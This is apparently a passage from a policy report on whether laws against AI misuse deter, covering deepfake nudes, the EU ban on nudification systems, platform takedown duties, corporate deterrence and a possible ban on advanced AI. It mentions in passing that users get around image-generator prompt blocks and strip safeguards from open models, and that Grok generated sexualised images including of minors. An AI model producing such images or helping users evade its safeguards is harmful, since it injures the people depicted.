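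A repeat of the survey could easily miss a real improvement. The 1.2 per cent represents about 20 of the 1,641 South Koreans who took part. If the new law halved offending, a second survey of the same size would find about ten, and that difference could well be due to chance. The questions would also have to cover only the past year, because the number of people who have ever made a deepfake cannot fall quickly, however effective a law is.

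Police figures would be larger but harder to interpret. A new law makes more acts count as crimes, and the publicity encourages more victims to come forward, so recorded offences could rise even if offending fell. To find out whether the law had deterred anyone, researchers would need large surveys before and after the change, preferably also in a similar country that had not changed its law. The surveys would also need to include children, since the 2023 survey covered only adults and some of the best-known cases involve schools.

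### People already planning a serious crime

A person who intends to kill many people, or to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom, has already accepted the risk of a long prison sentence. Making the use of AI a separate crime adds little to that risk, and neither sentence matters to an attacker who expects to die. Suppose he expects to survive, and thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and would then spend 30 years in prison. His expected sentence is 15 years. An AI offence with a five-year sentence raises that to 17.5 years if he serves the terms one after the other, and leaves it unchanged if he serves them at the same time.

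California's "three strikes" law seems to have deterred even some people with serious criminal records, but they faced a large increase in the penalty for their next offence. An AI offence would add only a little to the penalty a determined offender already faces for the crime they are planning, and that penalty has already failed to deter them.

The law may have more influence on the people around a determined offender than on the offender himself. Someone planning an attack may need a friend to lend an account, a colleague to answer technical questions or a seller who does not ask what the work is for. These people may have little to gain from helping and a lot to lose. If an AI offence makes it clear that their help is a crime, some will refuse and one or two may report him, which could obstruct the attack. This would not work against someone who needs no help, and capable AI systems may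 make such people more common.

The stronger argument for the offence is that it lets the police step in earlier. If they learn that someone has asked an AI system for help with an attack, they may not yet be able to prove an attempt or a conspiracy. A separate offence would allow them to arrest that person before anyone was hurt. This benefit does not depend on deterrence. Even if the law deterred none of ten would-be attackers, it would be worth having if it led the police to two of them in time. Cannabis surveys cannot show what such arrests would prevent, because they measure whether people refrain from an act.

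How much the new offence adds depends on existing law. Many countries already punish people for preparing certain grave crimes, and there it helps only in cases that existing offences miss. Those are most likely to be cases where prosecutors can prove what a person asked for but not what he meant to do with it. Covering such cases means punishing people without proof of a harmful purpose, which could include a novelist, a safety researcher or a curious student who typed something similar. Requiring proof of intent would protect them but remove much of the new offence's advantage over existing law.

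If preparing an attack brought the same sentence as committing one, a person who had already broken the AI law would have less reason to stop. A much lower sentence for preparation, or leniency for those who abandon the plan and confess, would give that person more reason to turn back.

Early arrest also requires someone to notice the preparation, which is much less likely if the person runs an open-weight model at home.

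## Bans on supplying an AI tool: the European rule against nudification systems

A supply ban can make a tool scarcer, more expensive or harder to get, so some people who would have used it never get the chance, even if they have never heard of the ban. Cannabis surveys largely miss this effect, although Jacobi and Sovinsky estimate that limited access mattered more in Australia than illegality itself did.

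The surveys also don't show how suppliers respond to bans, because suppliers can compare their revenue with the likely fine and may be based on another continent. The European Union's ban on nudification systems provides some direct evidence, but so far only from its first days.

### What the rule prohibits

The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which legislators amended in July 2026. Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The vote is a poor measure of support for the ban because the amendment also postponed many companies' obligations under the Act.

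The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, with narrow exceptions for work such as police investigations and safety testing.

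A company may not put an AI system on the EU market if the system is designed to make this material. The ban also applies if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the company lacks adequate safeguards. It therefore extends to general chatbots and image generators. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors.

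The rule on adults does not cover cartoons, nudes of invented people, or clothes-fitting apps that keep intimate parts covered. Brightening an existing intimate photograph does not count as manipulation, but exposing more of the body does. Companies may still develop the ability to produce such images, provided they don't release it without safeguards.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The amendment's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including removing material from the training data, teaching a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article itself seems to set a stricter test, that safeguards should "reliably prevent" the material.

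The two phrases can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one image. If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. A good filter may therefore be inadequate unless the provider also notices people who keep trying. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that OpenAI and Google already block prompts for such images, but that users can get around the blocks.

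A service that makes intimate images of consenting adults needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A box for the uploader to tick can hardly meet that standard, since it records only the uploader's claim that the person consented.

Developers of open-weight models cannot recall copies of them, so under the preamble, corrective measures are judged in light of how the developer released the system. According to Köver, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified version, which counts as a new system. That seems fairer than blaming the original developer for every later change, but the authorities then have to find whoever made the change.

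### Whether the ban covers private users

The ban on use applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines as people or organisations that use an AI system under their authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The July amendment changed other definitions in the Act but not this one. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate for his own amusement, but it does cover a studio that makes them for customers. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes the systems as ones that people cannot use in the EU, which could mislead private users.

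The student may still be committing a crime under other laws. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise producing such an image and then making it accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to comply. If the student shows nobody the image, his liability depends on national law.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For most companies the higher amount applies, but for small and medium-sized ones it is the lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €1 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €70,000.

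National authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of the largest platforms and search engines. The Office would probably handle a case like Grok's, while a small nudification site would usually fall to a national authority. A national authority can ask the Office to act on a system the Office supervises, and should hear within four months whether the Office will do so. Victims can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

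Some national authorities were barely ready to enforce the ban. Köver reports that Germany's regulator had received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. Ireland's AI Office was five months old when the ban took effect. A week earlier, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times.

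The Act applies to providers wherever they are, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. But a regulator in Bonn may find it hard to collect a fine from an anonymous company on another continent.

### The first-day audit

On the morning of 2 December, Mantzarlis and Shultz, writing for Indicator, which investigates digital deception, checked whether the ten most-visited nudification sites could be reached from Germany and Italy. Nine were still accessible in both countries. The sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million from the EU, according to the web analytics company Similarweb.

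That afternoon nine of the ten were still online, according to research that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) attributes the analysis to Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank. Shultz holds a fellowship there, so the two results are probably not independent. But anyone could have checked that day whether the sites loaded.

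Mantzarlis and Shultz also tested the safeguards of ten sites. To avoid using a real person's photograph without consent, they uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture. No site rejected it because of its content. Eight started to undress the person without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up where users confirmed they had consent.

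The test does not prove that any site broke the law, because the rule protects identifiable people and the person in the picture did not exist. A site could in theory recognise invented faces and accept only those. That seems unlikely for businesses whose most visible safeguard is a checkbox, but a regulator would need better evidence before imposing a fine. Mantzarlis and Shultz propose giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads, or creating a legal exemption for tests with real images donated for the purpose.

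### What a first-day check can show

After the law was signed, operators had almost five months to close or block European visitors before the ban began. At least nine of the largest did neither. The check is therefore good evidence that the threat of a fine alone, before any authority had enforced the ban, did not drive most of the big sites out of the EU.

A rough calculation suggests why. About a sixth of the visits came from the EU. If Europeans also account for a sixth of the revenue of a site that earns €1 million a year, leaving the EU would cost it about €167,000 a year in sales. With a 10 per cent chance of the maximum €70,000 fine, the expected fine is

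0.10 × €70,000 = €7,000.

Even if a fine were certain, an operator would still profit if it kept more than about 42 cents of each euro it earned from Europeans. Repeated fines, court cases or an order to withdraw the system could change that, but an operator who doesn't expect to be found has little reason to worry about them.

The check shows much less about suppliers in general. It covered only the most visited sites, which probably had the most to lose by leaving. A site that closed in the summer would not have appeared in a ranking of recent traffic. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 such sites in the spring. If a third of the smaller ones had closed to Europeans by December, a check of the top ten would not have detected that.

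The one site that had gone offline operated under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU. The ban may deter operators whom a European court can easily reach, but this is a single case, and the site may have closed for another reason.

The audit also provides no information about users. Its figures for visits are from October, before the ban, and one person may visit many times without making an image. To estimate the effect on use, researchers could compare the percentage change in visits from the EU with the change elsewhere, as Umbach and colleagues did for Google's warnings. But this comparison can be misleading if users hide their location. Suppose recorded monthly visits from the EU fall from 6.3 million to 4.3 million, but half of the missing 2 million are still made by Europeans who now appear to be elsewhere. Visits would seem to fall by 32 per cent in the EU and rise by 3 per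 cent elsewhere, an apparent effect of 35 percentage points. Europeans would actually have reduced their visits by only 16 per cent.

### The Commission turns to the intermediaries

On the day the ban started, the European Commission sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how they prevent the spread of nudification apps and whether they had properly assessed the risks. Its press release announced no action against any nudification site.

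Regulators can easily find commercial nudification sites, because the sites have to be visible to their customers. It is harder to find the owners and make them pay. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The comparison fits the lack of enforcement but is slightly off, because a speeding driver or a cannabis user may escape notice more easily than a commercial site.

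This makes intermediaries an attractive target, because they are easier to identify than the sites' owners and many have offices in Europe and a lot to lose. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the sites still relied on mainstream companies, including Google and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. They also found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites.

Search engines matter mainly to people looking for such a site for the first time. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) reports these traffic sources for the ten largest sites in its study.

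| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Directly, for example from a bookmark | 52.4% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other sites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% |

Removing these sites from search results would directly affect about a quarter of visits. The long-term effect could be larger, because some people who now go straight to a site must have found it through a search. Removing results would also be more effective after a takedown, when regular customers have to look for a new address. *10 Nudify websites examined* (Offlimits, November 2025), from a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, reported that such sites were easy to find through search engines.

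App stores have more control over what they distribute, but it is hard to tell how well they use it. Offlimits found no apps specifically for making nudes in Apple's and Google's stores, and concluded that the stores had apparently banned them successfully. Four months later, ISD easily found nudification apps in both stores. Offlimits may have missed apps that present themselves as ordinary photo editors, or new ones may have arrived. By June 2026 the apps no longer appeared when ISD repeated its searches, so the stores had evidently acted. They did so before the EU ban applied, so the ban cannot be the only reason the apps disappeared.

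Payment companies could make the trade less profitable, but operators have already found ways around them. According to ISD, many sites display the logos of familiar payment services to win customers' trust, then route the transaction through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Some customers may give up when that happens. But most sites offer a few free images, so a person who wants only one may never have to pay, and a paid image can cost as little as $1.

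Hosting companies look like a better target, because ISD found that the sites rely on highly concentrated infrastructure and that a small number of connected groups run many of them. If a host refused to serve one group, several sites might go down at once. But owning several sites also helps the operators, who can send customers of a closed site to another they own.

Pressure on one company can work without ending the trade. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* says Meta blocked some search terms and sued a provider that advertised on its platform, but cites research showing that the problem remained widespread.

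### Takedowns of paid cyberattack services

Besides advertising against DDoS attacks, police have repeatedly closed the websites that sell them. These sites resemble nudification sites in that they are cheap and easy to use, and a new operator can copy an existing site. Researchers have measured DDoS attacks before and after the closures, but nobody has yet done the same for fake nudes.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examines the earlier interventions, and *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) examines the later ones.

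| Intervention | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its section for these services, 2016 | Fell | 13 weeks |
| The FBI leads takedowns and arrests, December 2018 | Fell by about a third | At least 10 weeks |
| Police in several countries seize sites, December 2022 | Fell by 20 to 40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize more sites, May 2023 | Little or no fall | – |

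Over half of the sites seized in December 2022 came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in May 2023 came back, typically within two days. The sites that reappeared under new addresses looked much the same but received 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than before.

So a takedown can badly damage a particular business while doing much less to reduce the harm. Some customers probably gave up, but the quick recovery in attacks suggests that many found another supplier. The figures don't show exactly how many switched, because the global count includes attacks from other sources and the seized sites had only part of the market.

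The forum's decision is a useful precedent for search engines and app stores. The forum closed only a place where sellers found customers, not the attack services themselves, yet attacks were lower for about three months. That was longer than the effect of the 2022 seizures, though the comparison is loose because the market had changed in the meantime. The repeated operations may also have had more effect than the attack counts show. Vu and colleagues found signs in online discussions that users felt less safe, and some operators left the business.

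If nudification sites follow the same pattern, a single round of closures might reduce use for a few weeks, and regulators would have to keep closing sites to keep it down. Closures may work somewhat better against fake nudes, since many of the people who make them seem weakly motivated and might not bother to look for a new site.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

A provider that obeys a regulator may block access to its tool across a whole country, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in Italy. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The order was addressed to the company and did not make it an offence for an Italian to use ChatGPT.

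*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with a weighted mix of other European countries that had similar earlier trends, using daily data on Google searches and the Tor network. Use of tools for getting around the block rose significantly in Italy.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also tracked the coding output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and elsewhere. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. They attribute the disruption partly to the effort of finding a way around the block. A fall of half is surprisingly large for a tool that many developers had used for only a few months. Their later analysis of more than 36,000 developers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced developers briefly produced more and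 better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The rise in circumvention is therefore more reliable evidence than the fall in output.

Even so, the block may have stopped many people. Use of circumvention tools rose, but most users may not have adopted one, and the study did not measure how many Italians stopped using ChatGPT. Someone who was only curious about it could easily have waited a month. Developers who used it for work had a stronger reason to get around the block, and the skills to do it.

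Unlike OpenAI, most of the large nudification sites have not withdrawn. If some did block Europeans, the Italian case suggests that some users would disguise their location. Others would try another site. Switching was harder for Italians in 2023 because ChatGPT had few close substitutes.

### Where users go instead

Displacement determines how much of a supply ban's apparent success is real. If sites that produce 100,000 images a month for Europeans close, and users make 60,000 of those images elsewhere, the ban prevents only

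100,000 − 60,000 = 40,000 images a month.

That would still be a large benefit. Critics who say users will go elsewhere often overlook the ones who don't. But if we judged the ban by the number of closed sites, or by the visits they lost, it would appear to have prevented all 100,000.

The effect of a takedown also depends on where users go next. A later takedown can still reach those who move to another hosted site, but not those who learn to run an open-weight model at home, where they pay nothing per image. If 100 customers each made the same number of images, and 90 stop while the other ten make ten times as many, the total does not change.

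Private models take more skill to use, which limits this kind of displacement, but other people are willing to teach newcomers. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 360,000 posts and comments from two online forums between June and November 2025. It found that members who shared tools and answered technical questions were linked to 56 per cent of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. This does not prove that the help was decisive, since the newcomers who asked for it may have already decided to make images.

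Medeiros and colleagues also describe how sharing moves to temporary file-hosting services and private messaging apps in response to enforcement. Many forum members knew about the relevant laws but did not worry about them. This is a bad sign for deterrence, although anyone the laws had scared away would no longer be posting. More encouragingly, one large library of image models adopted a policy on models that imitate real people, and the policy had a measurable effect.

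The European ban may not reach many of these helpers. Under the AI Act, a system counts as being on the market only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. A hobbyist who anonymously gives away an altered model may therefore fall outside the ban on supply, and a person who only writes instructions does not supply a system. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis and Shultz examined appeared to use an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Closing those sites would not remove the model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

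## Companies, large AI developers and states

Many AI bans apply to companies, and a ban on developing very capable systems would also depend on governments. Cannabis surveys contain no information about how either would respond.

### How a company differs from a cannabis user

Most cannabis users can expect the police never to notice them. But a company that openly sells an AI system has a name, an office and a bank account, so a regulator can find it. It can also lose lawsuits, investors and access to markets.

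Enforcement against one company can prevent a very large number of acts. *Mapping the Burden*, by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, cites an estimate that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images within days of X adding its image editor to the main interface in late 2025. X could have prevented most of these images by leaving out one feature, whereas the police would have had to pursue a great many users.

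But a company has options that few cannabis users have. It can treat a fine as a business cost, or leave the market, as OpenAI briefly did in Italy. It can also try to get the ban struck down. In July 2026 xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block Minnesota's new law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun such apps, but he considers the law far too broad and expects it to fail in court.

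Legal pressure on a company can also affect its users. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn (2026) report that xAI, which faces lawsuits over Grok's images, has sued a user over child abuse material. Police have arrested several people for making such material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. A rule aimed at suppliers may therefore also make users more likely to be detected.

Within a company, moral objections to breaking the law have to come from employees. An engineer who would ignore a workplace rule may refuse to help commit a crime, or may report it. But when several departments share a decision, each can assume that another has checked the law.

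### Research on deterring companies

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. It compared laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of measures. Of the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and the result varied with the type of study. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both companies and the individuals in them.

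Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend combining regular inspections with cooperation or education for the industry, and expect a mixture of measures to work best. That is plausible, because companies break rules for different reasons. Some don't know how to comply and need guidance, while others know but don't care, and need to expect an inspection and a penalty.

An earlier review by the same group, published in 2014, found no significant effect on companies from laws (five studies), regulatory policies (18) or punitive sanctions (10). CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence* uses this review to rate the single measures "Ineffective". CrimeSolutions takes the result for laws to mean that they did not reduce corporate crime, but five studies could easily miss a real effect. All of these studies also compared companies at a single point in time. Such comparisons can make effective inspections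 look useless if inspectors visit the companies they already suspect.

The later review, by Schell-Busey and colleagues, also has weaknesses. The evaluation organisation 3ie gives it a confidence level of "low" in its map of research on the rule of law. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite 2016) praises the reviewers' diligence but says the available studies have limitations for most of the tests. Three of the reviewers planned an update in 2020, which 3ie lists as ongoing. The finding on combined measures is therefore not firm, though it is the best general guide available.

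More recent work suggests that regulators should not treat all companies alike. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally, some often and others never. Companies rarely faced criminal penalties. Kluin and colleagues warn that too much oversight can provoke defiance if managers think it unfair, much as Tyler argues about individuals.

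They also suggest a company that keeps breaking one kind of rule may lack the expertise to follow it, while one that breaks many kinds probably has a deeper problem. A chatbot developer whose filter misses some fake nudes might respond well to testing and advice. A nudification site exists to make those images, so advice on preventing them is unlikely to help.

### The copyright audit of X

An experiment on X shows how differently a company can treat a legal demand and a request under its own rules. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to make nude pictures of five fictional women and checked that none resembled a real person. They posted each picture ten times, using ten new accounts. They reported 25 of the 50 posts as copyright infringement and the other 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. All the reports said that the woman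 in the picture did not consent to the post.

X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average, but removed none of the other 25 in three weeks. It temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group and took no action against the other five, although its policy calls for permanently suspending people who post such images.

Qiwei Li, the lead researcher, concludes that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (quoted in Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). The audit largely supports this for X, because the pictures were the same in both groups. But the two kinds of report also differed in other ways. A copyright report requires a full name, a street address and a formal legal statement, and the moderator doesn't have to judge whether someone consented to a nude picture on a site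 that allows consensual ones. X also handled the copyright reports in batches, one for each invented woman, so the 25 removals may represent only about five decisions. Even so, paperwork alone seems unlikely to explain why X removed all the pictures reported under copyright and none of the others.

X removed the pictures even though the copyright owners in these reports did not exist. A threat of legal liability may produce quick removals partly because it gives a company little reason to check whether a complaint is true.

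The result also comes from a rule that is unusually easy to enforce. The person who complains identifies the exact picture and can check whether the platform has removed it, so the platform can hardly expect a failure to go unnoticed. Compliance with a ban on a general capability is harder to check, because a regulator has to find out what the system will do for users who try to get round its safeguards.

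Apple and Google have also been weak at enforcing their own rules against nudification apps. Harlan and colleagues cite an April 2026 Tech Transparency Project study that searched both stores and found apps with a combined 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue.

### Platforms under the Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act was signed in May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request if the person shown did not consent to its publication. Platforms must also remove known identical copies. This second requirement could make a large difference, because when Li and colleagues tested duplicates on X before their audit, reporting one copy did not lead to the removal of another.

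The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. Before the deadline, it wrote to more than a dozen companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Puts Tech Companies on Alert for Nonconsensual Images Law* (2026). The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints on the day the duty began, and the next day it sent warning letters to 12 nudification sites. In the letters, it threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026).

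In June, the Justice Department seized websites that had published deepfake nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, describes the seizure as a criminal action, so it provides little evidence about whether ordinary platforms meet the 48-hour deadline. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims what to do if a platform missed the deadline. The agency does not appear to have taken a platform to court over the removal duty.

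There is more evidence about how platforms behaved just before the duty began. Harlan and colleagues tested the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. They found it confusing and burdensome, and most platforms tended to leave reported images visible instead of removing them before checking. X's policy still referred to pictures "taken" without consent, a word that fits AI-generated images poorly. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, who described hostile and opaque systems that seldom led to meaningful action.

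So a year's notice did not lead the platforms to fix their reporting systems well before the deadline. A company that faces no penalty until 19 May has little reason to finish early, so this doesn't show that the platforms broke the law afterwards. Repeating the X audit would be a much better test of whether they complied, but nobody seems to have published a repeat. The Act does not require platforms to publish removal figures, though Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges them to do so.

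The Act may also lead platforms to remove too much. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, describes the incentive as "shoot first, ask questions never", according to CTV News' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes*. Suppose a platform thinks that leaving a disputed picture online carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of the maximum penalty. The expected cost is

$53,088 ÷ 10,000 = $5.31,

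which is probably far more than the platform would earn from one picture. A careful check might also cost more than $5.31 in staff time. Meanwhile, the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims, objects that it has no safeguards against false complaints. The cheapest course is therefore to remove almost anything that someone reports.

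Even if every platform complied fully, some images would stay in circulation. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that many spread through private groups and disappearing messages that victims cannot see. It is also unclear whether the duty to remove images covers an AI company that makes them but does not host what users post.

### When a fine outweighs the gain

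The European ban on nudification systems applies before anyone makes an image, and for large companies the maximum fine is at least 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A company that cares only about money compares this with what it earns from the banned feature. If p is its chance of receiving the maximum fine, T its turnover and G its profit from the feature, it is better off complying when

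p × 0.07 × T > G.

A company with a turnover of €1 billion faces a maximum fine of €70 million. The table shows the largest profit that the expected fine would outweigh.

| Chance of the maximum fine | Expected fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €0.7 million | 0.07% |
| 10% | €7 million | 0.7% |
| 25% | €17.5 million | 1.75% |
| 50% | €35 million | 3.5% |
| 100% | €70 million | 7% |

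Suppose the feature earns €10 million a year and the maximum fine is €70 million. The company should drop the feature if the chance of the maximum fine is above 10 ÷ 70, or about 14 per cent. But if the regulator takes three years to reach a decision, the company earns €30 million in the meantime, and the chance has to exceed about 43 per cent. If the regulator then fines it only €14 million, a fifth of the maximum, the company makes a profit even if it is certain to be fined.

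Other losses can matter more than the fine. If an adverse decision would also cost the company €100 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the total loss is €170 million. If the chance of such a decision is about 18 per cent, the expected loss outweighs three years of profit. This may be one reason combinations of measures do better than single ones in the corporate research.

A fine based on total turnover threatens a diversified company much more than a specialist. Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate that the trade in non-consensual intimate images is worth $36 million a year. If a company with a turnover of $10 billion took over the whole trade and had no costs, its maximum fine would be $700 million, so a 5 per cent chance of that fine would almost cancel the gain. But a site that sells only fake nudes can profit even if a fine is certain.

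### The case that a ban on advanced AI is enforceable

Some people want governments to ban the development of AI systems more capable than today's systems or than humans. A fine set as a percentage of turnover would probably not deter a developer that expected such a system to double its turnover. Governments would have to be able to stop the work, by shutting down data centres or prosecuting executives.

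Supporters of a ban can argue that enforcement is feasible because there are few developers to watch. Training a leading model is harder to hide than growing cannabis, because it takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Few factories can make the best chips, and they depend on machines sold only by ASML, a Dutch company. Governments could track chips from the factory, license large data centres and require records of big training runs.

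A ban could also work through people who don't want to break the law. A developer needs investors, suppliers and hundreds of skilled employees, and many of them would leave an openly criminal project. Even if a small group could continue in secret, it would have trouble raising billions of dollars.

The banned act is hard to define. A developer may not know what a system can do until after training it, so a rule based on capability might take effect too late. A limit on computing power is easier to check in advance, but it becomes outdated as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the number required halves every year. After five years, it would take about 3,100. The authorities would then have to watch far more data centres, and the ban could gradually become unenforceable.

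### The case that rival states and spreading know-how defeat it

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) argues that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders but cannot stop its development worldwide. He gives three reasons: inspectors could not verify compliance, states would put their own interests first, and the benefits of AI would make a long ban unpopular.

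On verification, he contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. AI developers use commercially available chips and published methods, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He argues that training a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on rented computers looks the same from the outside as running a weather forecast.

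That example supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. A model of that size is small by leading developers' standards, and a ban on the most capable systems would target much larger projects. Koonin himself notes that frontier development is concentrated in a few private companies. His argument is stronger for later years, when smaller projects may match today's leading ones.

Koonin's point about self-interest is harder to answer. A government that obeys a ban while its rival secretly carries on could fall behind in intelligence, cyber operations and weapons. The more useful AI becomes in war, the larger the gain from cheating. He also thinks the burden would be uneven, because outsiders could observe compliance more easily in an open democracy than in a closed dictatorship. No world police force can punish a powerful state, so the main deterrent is how other states would respond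 if they found out.

However, the mutual danger could make states more willing to agree. Koonin mentions a companion paper in which the historian Niall Ferguson argues for a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control. If both governments believe an uncontrolled system could harm them, each has less to gain from cheating. Koonin's comparison with climate agreements, where a country pays to cut emissions but shares the benefit with everyone, would then fit less well.

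His argument about benefits also depends on what the ban covers. He says countries would give up better cancer diagnosis and weather forecasts. But a ban on systems more capable than today's would let doctors and forecasters keep the ones they have and lose only future improvements. Those improvements could still be very valuable, so political support for the ban might fade if the danger did not become visible.

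Governments have not come close to such a ban. According to Koonin, a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and ruled out using the order to justify mandatory licensing.

### A treaty the Soviet Union secretly broke

Koonin says that signatories have repeatedly violated the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The best-known case is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectorate. After signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

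In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

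The case shows that a state can sign a ban and break it on a huge scale for almost two decades. The convention may still have helped keep other countries from pursuing biological weapons.

Verification would make cheats more likely to be caught, and it would reassure states that want to comply but fear that others will not. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Credible inspections might have weakened that excuse.

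Inspections need not be perfect to be useful, provided that a secret project takes long enough. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of discovering it each year, and each year is independent, a three-year project stays hidden with a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent.

If the yearly chance of discovery is only 10 per cent, the project has a 73 per cent chance of staying hidden. If the project takes six months, inspectors may miss it entirely. Koonin notes that Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded nuclear inspections for a time. Discovery deters only if other states are willing to respond.

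For AI, inspectors could count chips, measure data centres' electricity use and interview staff. Insiders may be especially valuable, as Pasechnik was. But counting chips does not reveal what they are computing, so a state could pass off a forbidden training run as ordinary commercial work unless inspectors could examine the records and code.

Governments may refuse inspections even if they intend to comply with a ban. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought inspections would endanger commercial secrets and its defences against biological attack. AI inspectors would ask to see the most valuable secrets of some of the world's richest companies, and perhaps military secrets too.
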